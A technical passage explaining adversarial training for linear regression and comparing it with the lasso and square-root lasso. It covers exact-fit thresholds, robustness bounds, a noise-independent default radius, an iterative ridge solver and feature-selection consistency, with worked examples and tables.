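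Exact fit at a positive setting therefore separates adversarial training from the lasso, but not from every method that adds a penalty to a loss. In this respect, adversarial training is closer to these two relatives than to the lasso, and with a single example it has the same solutions as they do. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded in 2023 that adversarial training departs from the usual split into loss and penalty. That conclusion rests on the form of its objective as well as on exact fit. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a version for nonlinear functions. The worst-case loss in that version is (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ measures the size of the function f, and the paper describes the loss and the regularization as "jointly shaped by the perturbation set".

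### Simulated data and wheat genomes

To test the theorem, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated 60 training examples with 200 independent Gaussian features and Gaussian noise in the outputs. They plotted the training error against 1/δ for adversarial training and against 1/λ for the lasso, over five random datasets. The lasso's error declined gradually as λ shrank, while adversarial training's error dropped abruptly to zero, up to numerical precision, at the calculated δ̄. They found the same abrupt drop with features that were noisy measurements of a single hidden variable, with random nonlinear transformations of the Diabetes features, and with genetic data.

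For the 60 examples, the threshold δ̄ also grew with the number of features. Extra features give the model more ways to fit the outputs with small coefficients, so leaving residuals helps less. With the transformed Diabetes features, δ̄ fell in absolute terms but grew relative to the size of the features, which shrank faster.

The genetic data came from the Diverse MAGIC wheat population, a set of 504 inbred lines with sequenced genomes. Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a continuous trait from genetic variants, using 252 lines for training and 252 for testing. They drew between 1,000 and 16,000 variants at random, repeated each experiment five times, and chose λ and δ by grid search.

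With 1,000 variants, the tuned lasso and tuned adversarial training had clearly lower test error than the minimum-l1-norm interpolator. The gap narrowed as the number of variants grew, until all three methods performed about equally well. The minimum-l2-norm interpolator did better than the minimum-l1-norm one with 1,000 variants but worse with many more.

So an exact fit hurt prediction considerably at four features per example and very little at around 60. The experiment gives no reason to prefer tuned adversarial training to a tuned lasso for predicting unperturbed data. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* later compared the two methods on this population, using a default radius instead of a tuned one. Adversarial training explained 35% of the variance in the trait and the cross-validated lasso explained 38%, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges.

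### What the threshold implies for robustness

Since β̂ is the solution of adversarial training at radius δ̄, one might expect it to withstand attacks on new inputs when δ̄ is large. The closed form makes this precise. An l-infinity attack of radius δ_test adds δ_test‖β‖₁ to every absolute residual, so by the triangle inequality

attacked RMSE − clean RMSE ≤ δ_test‖β‖₁

where both errors are on new data. For the interpolator, the training objective at δ̄ is just (δ̄‖β̂‖₁)². Substituting this gives the bound in the 2023 paper:

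attacked RMSE − clean RMSE ≤ (δ_test/δ̄)·√(training objective at δ̄)

By another inequality in the same paper, the square root on the right is at most the mean absolute output. An attack with a tenth of the threshold radius therefore raises the RMSE by at most a tenth of the mean absolute output. The guarantee is weak at δ_test = δ̄, where it allows the RMSE to rise by as much as the mean absolute output. The bound limits only the gap, and a model with a small gap can still predict badly.

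The guarantee gets much worse if the norms in training and testing differ. If the model is the minimum-l2-norm interpolator and the attack has an l-infinity budget, the damage still depends on ‖β‖₁. With p features, ‖β‖₁ can be up to √p times ‖β‖₂, so the bound grows by a factor of √p, which is 100 for 10,000 features. The worst case is weight spread evenly over all features, which a small l2 norm encourages. This explains why some studies found that adding features made linear models more vulnerable, while Ribeiro and colleagues found that it made the minimum-l1-norm interpolator more robust to l-infinity attacks.

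### When fitting the noise does harm

An exact fit reproduces the noise in the training outputs, so its predictions on the training inputs differ from the noiseless values by exactly that noise. Their mean squared error stays near the noise variance σ², however large the number of examples n. A method that averages out the noise can reduce this error as n grows, so the recommended radius for noisy data is larger than δ̄ once n is large enough.

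How much fitting the noise increases error on new inputs depends on how the model distributes the noise across features. *When Does $\ell_2$-Boosting Overfit Benignly?* (Su, Li and Liu, 2026) analyzes a method that adds features greedily and ends at the minimum-l1-norm interpolator. It assumes independent Gaussian features and outputs that are pure noise. When p is much larger than n, the excess error falls only in proportion to σ²/log(p/n), compared with σ²n/p for the minimum-l2-norm interpolator. Going from 100 to 10,000 features per example halves the first rate and divides the second by 100. The l1 solution fits the noise with at most n features, which distorts predictions more than spreading it thinly over all p. The lasso avoids this error by leaving the noise in the residuals, and adversarial training can do the same at radii above δ̄.

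These rates do not account for the signal. A minimum-l2-norm solution also spreads the signal thinly, which may be why the l1 interpolator did better on the wheat data with many variants.

The exact fit is also hard to beat in some settings. If the outputs have no noise and few coefficients matter, basis pursuit can recover the true coefficients. *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers* (2020) shows that, under conditions on the features and the sparsity, basis pursuit does as well as any regularized method when nothing is known about the errors in advance. Regularization has an advantage when the errors are known to be independent and average to zero. The method in *Model selection with lasso-zero* (2018) overfits on purpose by solving basis pursuit problems, then discards the small coefficients.

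Noise affects robustness as well. Let β\* be the true coefficients and εᵢ the noise in output i. Applying the inequality from the proof to β\*, whose residuals are the noise, gives ‖β̂‖₁ ≤ ‖β\*‖₁ + (1/n)Σ|εᵢ|/δ̄. The gap between attacked and clean RMSE is therefore at most

δ_test‖β\*‖₁ + (δ_test/δ̄)·(1/n)Σ|εᵢ|

The first term is the bound for the true model. The second is the most that fitting the noise can add, and it is small if the noise is small or the attack is much weaker than δ̄.

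Outside these conditions, a minimum-norm estimator can have nearly optimal clean error while its error under attack grows without bound. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves this for data with non-negligible noise.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, find a similar split for smooth functions that need not be linear. Interpolation need not worsen the best achievable rate of clean error, but under attack it adds a term that depends on the largest noise value among the training points within the adversary's reach. The adversary can move an input onto the noisiest of those points, where the model reproduces the noise. More data puts more such points within reach, so at a fixed radius extra examples can make an interpolating model less robust. The flexible models they analyze can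 bend sharply around single points, which a linear model cannot do, so the result suggests a risk for linear regression but does not prove it.

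## Choosing the radius without knowing the noise

When the outputs are noisy, an exact fit is rarely the goal, so the analyst needs a way to choose a larger radius δ. Unlike a suitable λ for the lasso, a suitable δ does not depend on the noise level, which the analyst usually does not know.

### Why the lasso's penalty depends on the noise

Suppose the outputs follow yᵢ = β\*·xᵢ + εᵢ, with true coefficients β\* and noise εᵢ of standard deviation σ. A feature with no real effect will still correlate slightly with the noise by chance. At the true coefficients the residuals are the noise itself, so the lasso's zero condition keeps every irrelevant feature out only if

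λ ≥ 2‖Xᵀε‖∞/n

Doubling the noise doubles the right side, so λ has to double too.

The same quantity determines how well the lasso predicts. Let E = (1/n)‖X(β̂ − β\*)‖₂² be the in-sample prediction error, which is the mean squared gap between the fitted predictions and the noiseless outputs on the training inputs. The fitted coefficients β̂ have a lasso objective no higher than that of β\*. Substituting y = Xβ\* + ε and rearranging gives

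E ≤ (2/n)·εᵀX(β̂ − β\*) + λ(‖β\*‖₁ − ‖β̂‖₁)

The first term is at most (2/n)‖Xᵀε‖∞·(‖β̂‖₁ + ‖β\*‖₁). If λ satisfies the condition above, this is at most λ(‖β̂‖₁ + ‖β\*‖₁). The two terms in ‖β̂‖₁ then cancel, leaving E ≤ 2λ‖β\*‖₁.

Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) use a version with looser constants, adapted from a textbook by Wainwright: if λ > 3‖Xᵀε‖∞/n, then E ≤ 8λ‖β\*‖₁. In both versions, the guarantee doesn't apply if λ is too small, and the bound is ten times larger than necessary if λ is ten times too large.

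Estimating σ first is awkward because it requires residuals from a model that already fits well. With more features than examples, the least-squares residuals are all zero. Most analysts use cross-validation instead. They split the training data into parts, fit the lasso on all but one part for many values of λ, and measure the error on the part left out. They repeat this for each part and pick the λ with the lowest average error.

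### A radius in which the noise level cancels

For adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if

δ > 3‖Xᵀε‖∞ / ‖ε‖₁

then

E ≤ 8δ‖β\*‖₁·(‖ε‖₁/n + 10δ‖β\*‖₁)

The scale of the noise cancels in the required radius, so the analyst can choose δ without knowing the noise level. This fits with the cross term 2δ·MAE·‖β‖₁ in the objective, because noisier data have larger residuals, which automatically strengthen the penalty. The noise level still affects the bound through the mean absolute noise ‖ε‖₁/n.

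The proof starts from the optimality condition instead of comparing objectives. Write B = ‖β\*‖₁, B̂ = ‖β̂‖₁ and m = ‖ε‖₁/n. Multiplying the optimality condition by β̂ − β\* and bounding each term gives

E ≤ δm(4B/3 − B̂/6) + δ√E·(B + 3B̂/2) + δ²B̂(B − B̂)

The middle term has no counterpart in the lasso's proof and appears because the MAE of the fitted model can differ from m by as much as √E. The resulting inequality is quadratic in √E and has no solution if B̂ > 8B. The fitted l1 norm is therefore at most eight times the true one, and substituting this bound into the inequality gives the theorem.

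If the noise is Gaussian and no feature value exceeds M in absolute value, then ‖Xᵀε‖∞/n is, with high probability, at most a constant times Mσ√(log p / n), while ‖ε‖₁/n is close to 0.80σ. This leads to

- Lasso: λ proportional to Mσ√(log p / n)
- Adversarial training: δ proportional to M√(log p / n)

Both methods then have an error bound proportional to σ√(log p / n) once n is large. This is called the slow rate because quadrupling the number of examples only halves the bound. The lasso's rate cannot be improved without further assumptions about the features.

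The adversarial bound, however, contains the extra term 80δ²‖β\*‖₁², which does not shrink with the noise, so a lasso tuned with a known, small σ has the better guarantee. Both guarantees cover only predictions on the training inputs. They do not bound the error in the coefficients or establish which coefficients should be zero.

### A faster rate for sparse coefficients

Xie and Huo obtain a faster rate by assuming that at most s of the true coefficients are nonzero and that the features satisfy the restricted eigenvalue condition. This condition requires a positive number γ such that

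‖Xv‖₂ / √n ≥ γ‖v‖₂

for every vector v that is concentrated on a few features. Concentrated means that, for some set S of at most s features, the absolute entries of v outside S add up to no more than three times those inside it.

With more features than examples, some nonzero v has Xv = 0, so moving the coefficients along v leaves every prediction unchanged. The condition allows such a v only if it spreads its weight over many features. Two identical features violate the condition, because v can be 1 on the first, −1 on the second and zero elsewhere.

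Their theorem requires δ ≥ 2‖Xᵀε‖∞/‖ε‖₁ and concludes that

E ≤ 6δ²s·max{ (9/γ²)·(‖ε‖₁/n)², 164‖β\*‖₂² }

The proof has two cases. In the first, the l1 norm of β̂ is large enough relative to that of β\* to bound E directly. In the second, the error β̂ − β\* is concentrated in the sense just defined, so the restricted eigenvalue condition applies to it.

To get a radius that the analyst can compute, Xie and Huo assume Gaussian noise and scale each feature so that its mean square is at most 1. With high probability, ‖Xᵀε‖∞/n is then at most 2σ√(log p / n), and ‖ε‖₁/n is at least (√(2/π) − 1/10)σ. Doubling the ratio of the two gives

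δ = 4/(√(2/π) − 1/10)·√(log p / n) ≈ 5.7·√(log p / n)

(The May 2024 preprint prints the 1/10 inside the square root, which would make the constant about 5.5, but its proof supports 5.7.)

If σ and ‖β\*‖₂ stay bounded, the error is at most proportional to s·log p / n. No method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor over all s-sparse coefficient vectors. The lasso and the square-root lasso reach the same rate. The bound for adversarial training also contains ‖β\*‖₂², which again does not shrink with the noise.

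Xie and Huo checked the rate on simulated data with 500 features, eight of them relevant, and noise of standard deviation 0.1. They increased the number of examples, n, from 50 to 400 and set the radius proportional to 1/√n. On a logarithmic plot, the error fell with a slope of about −1, which matches the faster rate.

They also studied a version for features that come in groups, such as genes in the same pathway. The adversary's budget limits the overall length of the change within each group, which encourages whole groups of coefficients to be zero. If g of the L groups are relevant and contain k features in total, the bound is proportional to (k + g·log L)/n. In the simulation, the eight relevant features filled two of 125 groups, so this factor is about 18/n, compared with about 50/n for the ordinary version. The group version also had lower error in the simulation.

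### Trying out the constants

Suppose we have 100 examples, 1,000 independent standard Gaussian features, and outputs that are pure Gaussian noise ε. The ratio ‖Xᵀε‖∞/‖ε‖₁ then has a median of about 0.43 and a 95th percentile of about 0.51. Adversarial training sets every coefficient to zero once δ reaches this ratio.

For comparison, suppose the outputs have practically no noise and depend on a single feature, so that y = x₁. The ideal model has a coefficient of 1 on the first feature and zeros elsewhere. The first coefficient stays at exactly 1 until δ reaches the mean of |xᵢ₁|, about 0.80. It then decreases, reaching zero at the threshold for the zero model, Σxᵢ₁²/Σ|xᵢ₁|, which is about 1/0.80 = 1.25.

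| Radius | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 0.43 | Pure noise gives the zero model half the time |
| 0.51 | Pure noise gives the zero model 95% of the time |
| 0.80 | The noiseless signal starts to shrink |
| 0.85 | Twice the median noise ratio (Xie and Huo's condition) |
| 1.25 | The noiseless signal disappears |
| 1.28 | Three times the median noise ratio (Ribeiro and colleagues' condition) |
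| 1.51 | Xie and Huo's formula |

Both 1.28 and 1.51 are above 1.25, so an analyst who followed either recommendation literally would get a model with no features, even on data with almost no noise. The theorems still hold, because their bounds are loose enough to cover the zero model. At δ = 1.28, the bound of Ribeiro and colleagues is at least 130 times the error of always predicting zero. With 1,000 features and negligible noise, the bound would fall below that error at about 13,000 examples. Xie and Huo's bound would do so only at more than 200,000.

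The theorems therefore justify making δ proportional to √(log p / n) without using σ, but their constants are far too large to use as defaults. The lasso's factor of 3 does less harm in this example because its λ shrinks with the noise, so the penalty is tiny when the noise is.

### The default radius

*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* drops the factor of 3 and sets δ to the 95th percentile of the noise ratio. To compute it, the analyst

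1. draws n standard Gaussian numbers to serve as artificial noise ε,
2. calculates ‖Xᵀε‖∞/‖ε‖₁ using the real features,
3. repeats this many times and takes the value that 95% of the ratios fall below.

The calculation does not use the outputs or fit any models. If the outputs are Gaussian noise unrelated to the features, the default gives the zero model about 95% of the time.

In the setting with 100 examples and 1,000 features, the default radius is 0.51. The next table shows how this radius performs as the noise varies, when the true coefficient of the first feature is 1 and the others are zero. The corresponding lasso penalty, which removes pure noise 95% of the time, is 0.81σ. The calculation replaces sample averages with their expected values.

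| Noise σ | Adversarial training, δ = 0.51 | Lasso, λ = 0.81σ (σ known) | Lasso, λ = 0.81 (σ assumed to be 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.60 |

With one fixed radius, adversarial training shrinks the coefficient more as the noise increases. A lasso with known σ behaves roughly the same way, but shrinks the coefficient somewhat less at every noise level. A lasso with a fixed λ shrinks it by 0.40 even when there is no noise. At σ = 2, the fixed-λ lasso keeps more of the signal than adversarial training does, but its penalty is only half the size needed to exclude irrelevant features.

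Before the default was adopted, Ribeiro and colleagues used a different constant in their 2023 experiments on the wheat data. They multiplied the noise ratio by 0.5 because they had found the theorem's 3 too conservative. With this constant, adversarial training performed about as well as the cross-validated lasso. The theory makes it possible to choose the radius without knowing σ, but researchers still picked the constant by looking at results.

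### Performance on real data

*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* compares adversarial training at the default radius with a cross-validated lasso on eight regression datasets. The table gives R², the share of the variance in the test outputs that the model explains. A model with an R² of zero does no better than predicting the mean, and one with a negative R² does worse. The last two columns show R² after an l-infinity attack of radius 0.2 on the test inputs.

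| Dataset | Examples | Adversarial, default δ | Lasso, cross-validated | Adversarial, attacked | Lasso, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat genomes | 504 | 0.35 | 0.38 | – | – |
| Air pollution and mortality | 60 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Diabetes | 442 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| US crime | 1,994 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Abalone age | 4,177 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.37 |
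| Wine quality | 4,898 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 21,613 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Diamond prices | about 54,000 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

On the wheat data, the interquartile range over bootstrap samples is 0.27 to 0.46 for adversarial training and 0.27 to 0.41 for the lasso. On clean data, adversarial training with the default radius matches the cross-validated lasso on three of the eight datasets and scores 0.01 to 0.05 lower on the other five. These gaps are small given that the default radius needs no cross-validation, and the lasso does much worse without tuning. With scikit-learn's fixed default penalty, the lasso's R² was zero or slightly negative on all seven datasets other than wheat.

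The paper recommends the default especially for small datasets, where cross-validation can be unreliable. That is plausible, but these results don't support it. The largest gap in the lasso's favor is on the smallest dataset, which has 60 examples.

Under attack, adversarial training does better on all seven datasets tested. However, the default radius is designed to filter out noise, not to resist attacks. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and for the diamond data it would be only about 0.015 if the features have unit variance, compared with an attack radius of 0.2. An analyst who expects attacks of a known size has a reason to keep δ near that size however much data there is.

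### Solving the problem with repeated ridge regressions

A default radius saves little time if fitting the model once is slow. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* speeds this up by replacing the adversarial problem with a series of ridge regressions. The method relies on an identity for non-negative numbers a₀, …, aₚ:

(a₀ + a₁ + … + aₚ)² = min over η of (a₀²/η₀ + a₁²/η₁ + … + aₚ²/ηₚ)

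where the η's are positive and add up to 1. The minimum is at ηₜ = aₜ/(a₀ + … + aₚ) when all the a's are positive. For example, (3 + 0.5)² = 12.25, and with η = (6/7, 1/7) the right side is 10.5 + 1.75, which is also 12.25.

The worst-case loss on example i is a square of this kind, with a₀ = |rᵢ| and aⱼ = δ|βⱼ|. Once the η's are fixed, only squared residuals and squared coefficients remain, so the problem becomes a weighted ridge regression:

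minimize over β: Σwᵢrᵢ² + Σγⱼβⱼ²

The algorithm starts with equal weights, solves this problem, and then updates the weights from the new residuals and coefficients:

wᵢ = (|rᵢ| + δ‖β‖₁)/|rᵢ|  and  γⱼ = δ·Σᵢ(|rᵢ| + δ‖β‖₁)/|βⱼ|

It repeats these two steps until the coefficients stop changing. A coefficient near zero gets a very large γⱼ, which pushes it still closer to zero in the next round. A series of ridge regressions can therefore approach a sparse solution, even though none of them produces exact zeros.

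The four-point example is a check. At δ = 0.2 and coefficients (2.5, 0), the worst-case residuals sum to 10, so γ₁ = 0.2 × 10/2.5 = 0.8. A weighted ridge regression is at its minimum when Σwᵢrᵢxᵢ₁ = γ₁β₁. The left side is 3.5 − 2.5 + 2.5 − 1.5 = 2 and the right side is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, so another round would leave the first coefficient unchanged.

The method is fast because a ridge regression with n examples and p features requires solving a system of n or p equations, whichever is smaller. For the wheat data, with 504 lines and 55,067 genetic variants, that means 504 equations. The solver finished in under five minutes, whereas CVXPY, a general-purpose tool for convex optimization, had not finished after a day. The gap was smaller on subsets of the variants. With 30,000 variants, the solver took 42 seconds and CVXPY took 165, or 100 with a commercial solver. With 30 variants, the two took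 about the same time.

When n and p are both large, even the smaller system takes a lot of computation to solve. In that case, the paper recommends solving each ridge regression only approximately, with the conjugate gradient method, since the weights will change in the next round anyway.

Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) extend both the solver and the choice of radius to nonlinear functions. They replace ridge regression with kernel ridge regression, which builds a function from the similarities between inputs, and the algorithm again alternates between fitting and reweighting. A radius proportional to 1/√n gives an error bound proportional to σR/√n, where R measures the size of the true function. Kernel ridge regression achieves the same rate only if its penalty is proportional to σ/R. If the penalty is chosen without knowing that ratio, the bound grows to (σ² + R²)/√n. On several benchmarks,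 the default radius did at least as well as a cross-validated ridge penalty, although both methods used cross-validation to choose the width of the kernel. The penalty in this version behaves like an l2 norm, so the comparison does not involve sparsity.

### Is this an advantage over the square-root lasso?

The square-root lasso does not need σ either. An analyst can set its default in the same way, by simulating its threshold for pure noise, ‖Xᵀε‖∞/(√n‖ε‖₂). Independence from σ is therefore a reason to prefer adversarial training to the ordinary lasso, but not to the square-root lasso.

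The square-root lasso has one advantage over adversarial training. With independent standard Gaussian features, its threshold has the same distribution whatever the shape of the noise distribution, as long as the noise is independent of the features. The threshold for adversarial training is larger by a factor equal to the root mean square of the noise divided by its mean absolute value. This factor is about 1.25 for Gaussian noise and 1.41 for Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, so a default simulated with Gaussian noise would be about 11% too small for Laplace noise. If one of 100 noise values is an outlier 30 times the typical size, the required radius more than doubles, so a default based on Gaussian noise would let irrelevant features into the model.

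Ribeiro and colleagues cite computation as an advantage of adversarial training, because its objective is a sum of squared terms. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* also presents its solver as a practical advantage over the square-root lasso, but does not compare their running times. The square-root lasso can also be solved with a simple iterative method. For any τ > 0, the RMSE is at most RMSE²/(2τ) + τ/2, with equality when τ equals the RMSE. One can therefore alternate between fitting an ordinary lasso with penalty 2τλ and resetting τ to the new RMSE, as long as the fit is not exact. Each round can use existing lasso software, which is fast on problems with many features.

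## Whether the right coefficients are set to zero

Adversarial training can produce exact zeros and predict well while picking the wrong features. Suppose 10 of 1,000 features matter, and a model keeps those 10 but also gives tiny coefficients to 5 irrelevant ones. The model is sparse and may predict very well, but its support, the set of features with nonzero coefficients, is wrong. Sparsity and good prediction are therefore not enough to show that a method finds the true support. A method's selection is consistent if the probability of finding exactly the true support tends to 1 as the number of examples grows.

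### How fast the radius shrinks

Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, keep the number of features fixed, let n grow and set

δ = η/n^γ

where η and γ are positive constants. The random error in a least-squares coefficient shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the outcome depends on whether the radius shrinks faster or more slowly than that:

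- If γ > 1/2, the adversary's effect disappears in the limit. The coefficients have the same limiting distribution as those of least squares, with no exact zeros.
- If γ = 1/2, the noise and the adversary have effects of the same size. The limiting distribution combines the two.
- If γ < 1/2, the adversary's effect outweighs the noise. The error β̂ − β\*, multiplied by n^γ, converges to a fixed vector instead of a random one.

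To derive the result for γ = 1/2, write the coefficients as β\* + u/√n and multiply the change in the adversarial objective by n. As n grows, this approaches

−2W·u + uᵀCu + 2ηm·D(u) + η‖β\*‖₁·K·u

and √n(β̂ − β\*) converges to the u that minimizes it. Here C is the covariance matrix of the features, which have mean zero, and m is the mean absolute noise. W is a normal random vector with covariance σ²C, which represents chance correlations between the features and the noise. D(u) is the change in the l1 norm. A feature with a nonzero true coefficient contributes uⱼ·sign(β\*ⱼ) to it, and a null feature, whose true coefficient is zero, contributes |uⱼ|. K is the vector from the earlier comparison with the lasso, proportional to the expected product of the features and the sign of the noise. The δ²‖β‖₁² term of the objective changes too little to matter.

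Knight and Fu (2000), in *Asymptotics for Lasso-Type Estimators*, had already found the limit for the lasso. With λ = λ₀/√n, it minimizes

−2W·u + uᵀCu + λ₀D(u)

If K = 0, the two methods have the same limiting distribution, including the same chance of an exact zero, when λ₀ = 2ηm, or equivalently λ = 2δm. This λ is the data-dependent penalty 2δ·MAE, with the mean absolute noise in place of the mean absolute residual.

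K is zero if the noise is independent of the features. It is also zero if the noise has median zero at every value of the features, even if its spread varies with them.

### The chance of an exact zero

With independent standard Gaussian features and independent Gaussian noise, C is the identity matrix, K is zero and m is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. Each coefficient then has its own minimization problem. For a null feature, the problem is to minimize −2Wⱼu + u² + 2ηm|u|, and soft-thresholding gives zero when |Wⱼ| ≤ ηm. Since Wⱼ is σ times a standard normal variable Z, the limiting probability of an exact zero is

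P(|Z| ≤ η√(2/π))

The noise level σ cancels here, but for the lasso with λ = 1/√n the corresponding probability is P(|Z| ≤ 1/(2σ)), which is 0.38 when σ = 1 and 0.04 when σ = 10.

Z is the least-squares coefficient measured in standard errors, so adversarial training drops a null feature whose least-squares coefficient is within 0.80η standard errors of zero. It also shrinks the estimate of every true coefficient toward zero by the same amount. A larger η therefore removes more null features but adds more bias.

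The table shows this for Xie and Huo's simulation design, which has ten features with true coefficients 1, 0.8, −0.4 and seven zeros. The last column is the total expected squared error of the ten coefficients, in units of σ²/n. With these features, this total also measures the extra prediction error on new inputs.

| η | One null coefficient is zero | All seven are zero | Shrinkage of true coefficients, in standard errors | Total squared error |
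|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.6 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 2.4 | 20.2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 3.2 | 33.6 |

The total squared error is lowest at η ≈ 0.86, where the chance of removing all seven null features is below 1%. At η = 4 that chance is 99%, but the error is about five times the minimum and more than three times that of least squares. Tuning the radius for prediction will therefore usually leave some irrelevant features in the model. The lasso has the same problem. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, cite an earlier proof that, with uncorrelated features, the penalty that estimates the coefficients best does not select features consistently.

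### Is γ = 1/2 the only choice that works?

Xie and Huo claim that coefficients have a positive probability of being exactly zero in the limit only when γ = 1/2, and that selection is inconsistent for every γ. Both claims hold for γ > 1/2, where the limit is the same as for least squares. Selection is also inconsistent at γ = 1/2, because the probability of keeping a null feature does not go to zero.

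For γ < 1/2, however, both claims are wrong in general. They rest on the argument that the limit is not random and so cannot have positive probability at zero. But a nonrandom limit can be zero, and then it equals zero with probability 1. In the Gaussian design, the limit for a null feature is zero because it minimizes u² + 2ηm|u|.

A limit of zero does not prove that the coefficients themselves are zero, because they could approach zero without reaching it. The zero condition settles this. Fit the model using only the three true features, and let aᵢ and sᵢ be the resulting worst-case absolute residuals and residual signs. This model remains optimal with all ten features available if every null feature satisfies

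|Σaᵢsᵢxᵢⱼ| ≤ δΣaᵢ

The null features are independent of the outputs and the true features, and therefore of aᵢ and sᵢ. For given values of aᵢ and sᵢ, the sum on the left is normal with mean zero and standard deviation √(Σaᵢ²). The condition therefore holds with probability

P(|Z| ≤ √n·δ·(mean of aᵢ)/(root mean square of aᵢ))

For Gaussian residuals, the ratio of the mean to the root mean square is about 0.80, or higher if δ‖β‖₁ is not negligible. When γ < 1/2, the factor √n·δ = η·n^(1/2 − γ) grows without limit, so the probability of dropping all the null features tends to 1. The true coefficients stay nonzero because their estimates converge to the true values, so selection is consistent.

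The table gives the probability that all seven null coefficients are set to zero and the approximate shrinkage of each true coefficient for γ = 1/3 and γ = 1/2, with η = 1 and the ratio 0.80.

| Examples | All seven zero, γ = 1/3 | Shrinkage, γ = 1/3 | All seven zero, γ = 1/2 | Shrinkage, γ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.17σ | 0.02 | 0.08σ |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.08σ | 0.02 | 0.025σ |
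| 10,000 | more than 0.99 | 0.04σ | 0.02 | 0.008σ |

When selection is consistent, the errors in the true coefficients shrink more slowly than 1/√n. Zou describes the same trade-off for the lasso in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*. Penalties proportional to 1/√n select inconsistently. Penalties that shrink more slowly select consistently when the features are uncorrelated, but the estimates converge more slowly and their rescaled errors have a nonrandom limit.

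The probability formula does not require more examples than features. For 100 examples and 1,000 independent Gaussian features, the default radius of 0.51 gives a threshold of about 4.1 standard errors. This radius therefore has a 95% chance of excluding every null feature, both for pure noise and when a few features are relevant, whatever their coefficients are.

### Correlated features

When features are correlated, a slowly shrinking radius may not be enough. Suppose that γ < 1/2 and K = 0. The limiting errors in the true coefficients are then

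u = −ηm·C₁₁⁻¹·sign(β\*)

where C₁₁ is the covariance matrix of the true features and sign(β\*) lists the signs of their coefficients. Let C₂₁ hold the covariances between the null features and the true ones. The null coefficients can stay at zero in the limit only if

|C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹·sign(β\*)| ≤ 1

for every null feature. Both η and m have cancelled, so no choice of η can repair a violation.

Zhao and Yu call the strict version of this the irrepresentable condition. Each row of C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹ contains the coefficients from regressing one null feature on the true features. The condition holds if, for every null feature, the sum of these coefficients, each multiplied by the sign of the corresponding true coefficient, is less than 1 in absolute value. They prove that if the condition holds with some margin, the lasso selects consistently for any λ that goes to zero more slowly than 1/√n. If it fails, the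 lasso does not select consistently even with the best λ for each dataset. Zou independently proved a similar necessary condition. Since the limits of the two methods agree when K = 0, the condition also applies to adversarial training.

An example from Zhao and Yu has two independent true features and a null feature

x₃ = (2/3)x₁ + (2/3)x₂ + (1/3)e

where e is independent noise. All the features have variance 1. If the true coefficients are 2 and 3, the total is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 and the condition fails. In their simulation with 1,000 examples, the lasso picked up the null feature first and never dropped it. With coefficients −2 and 3, the total is zero, and the lasso could remove the null feature.

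Adversarial training fails here because the damage an adversary can do grows with the l1 norm of the weights. One unit of weight on x₃ contributes roughly the same to the prediction as 2/3 units on each of the true features, or 4/3 units in total. Moving weight to x₃ therefore reduces the l1 norm, though it adds a little noise. For Gaussian data with σ = 1 and a small radius, adversarial training gives x₃ a coefficient of about 2.4δ and reduces each true coefficient by the same amount.

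Zhao and Yu generated random correlation matrices to see how restrictive the condition is, assuming that all true coefficients were positive. With eight features, the condition always held if one was relevant, but only 34% of the time if four were. With 32 features, of which 16 were relevant, it held 1.3% of the time. The condition is guaranteed to hold with s relevant features if every correlation is below 1/(2s − 1), which is 1/9 for five relevant features.

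Meeting the condition by a small margin may not help much in practice. Knight and Fu calculated the lasso's limiting distribution for one true and one null feature with a correlation of 0.97. Raising λ₀/σ from 1 to 5 increased the probability of dropping the null feature only from 0.53 to 0.62. For adversarial training with Gaussian noise, these penalties correspond to η ≈ 0.6 and η ≈ 3.1. Raising the probability to 0.99 would take η ≈ 23, compared with about 3.2 for uncorrelated features.

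If K is not zero, adversarial training can also fail where the lasso succeeds. With uncorrelated features and γ < 1/2, it drops null feature j only if

‖β\*‖₁·|E[xⱼ·sign(ε)]| ≤ E|ε|

where E denotes an expected value and ε is the noise. Suppose that a null feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When it is 1, the noise is 3 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. When it is −1, the noise has the opposite signs. The other features are independent of both.

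The noise averages zero whatever the null feature's value, so the two are uncorrelated, and the lasso drops the feature if λ shrinks slowly enough. But the noise usually has the opposite sign to the feature, so a small negative coefficient lowers the mean absolute error. The expected product of the feature and the noise sign is −0.5, and the mean absolute noise is 1.5, so adversarial training drops the feature only if the l1 norm of the true coefficients is at most 1.5/0.5 = 3. If the norm is 5, the fitted coefficient approaches −δ instead of being exactly zero.

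### Duplicate features and units

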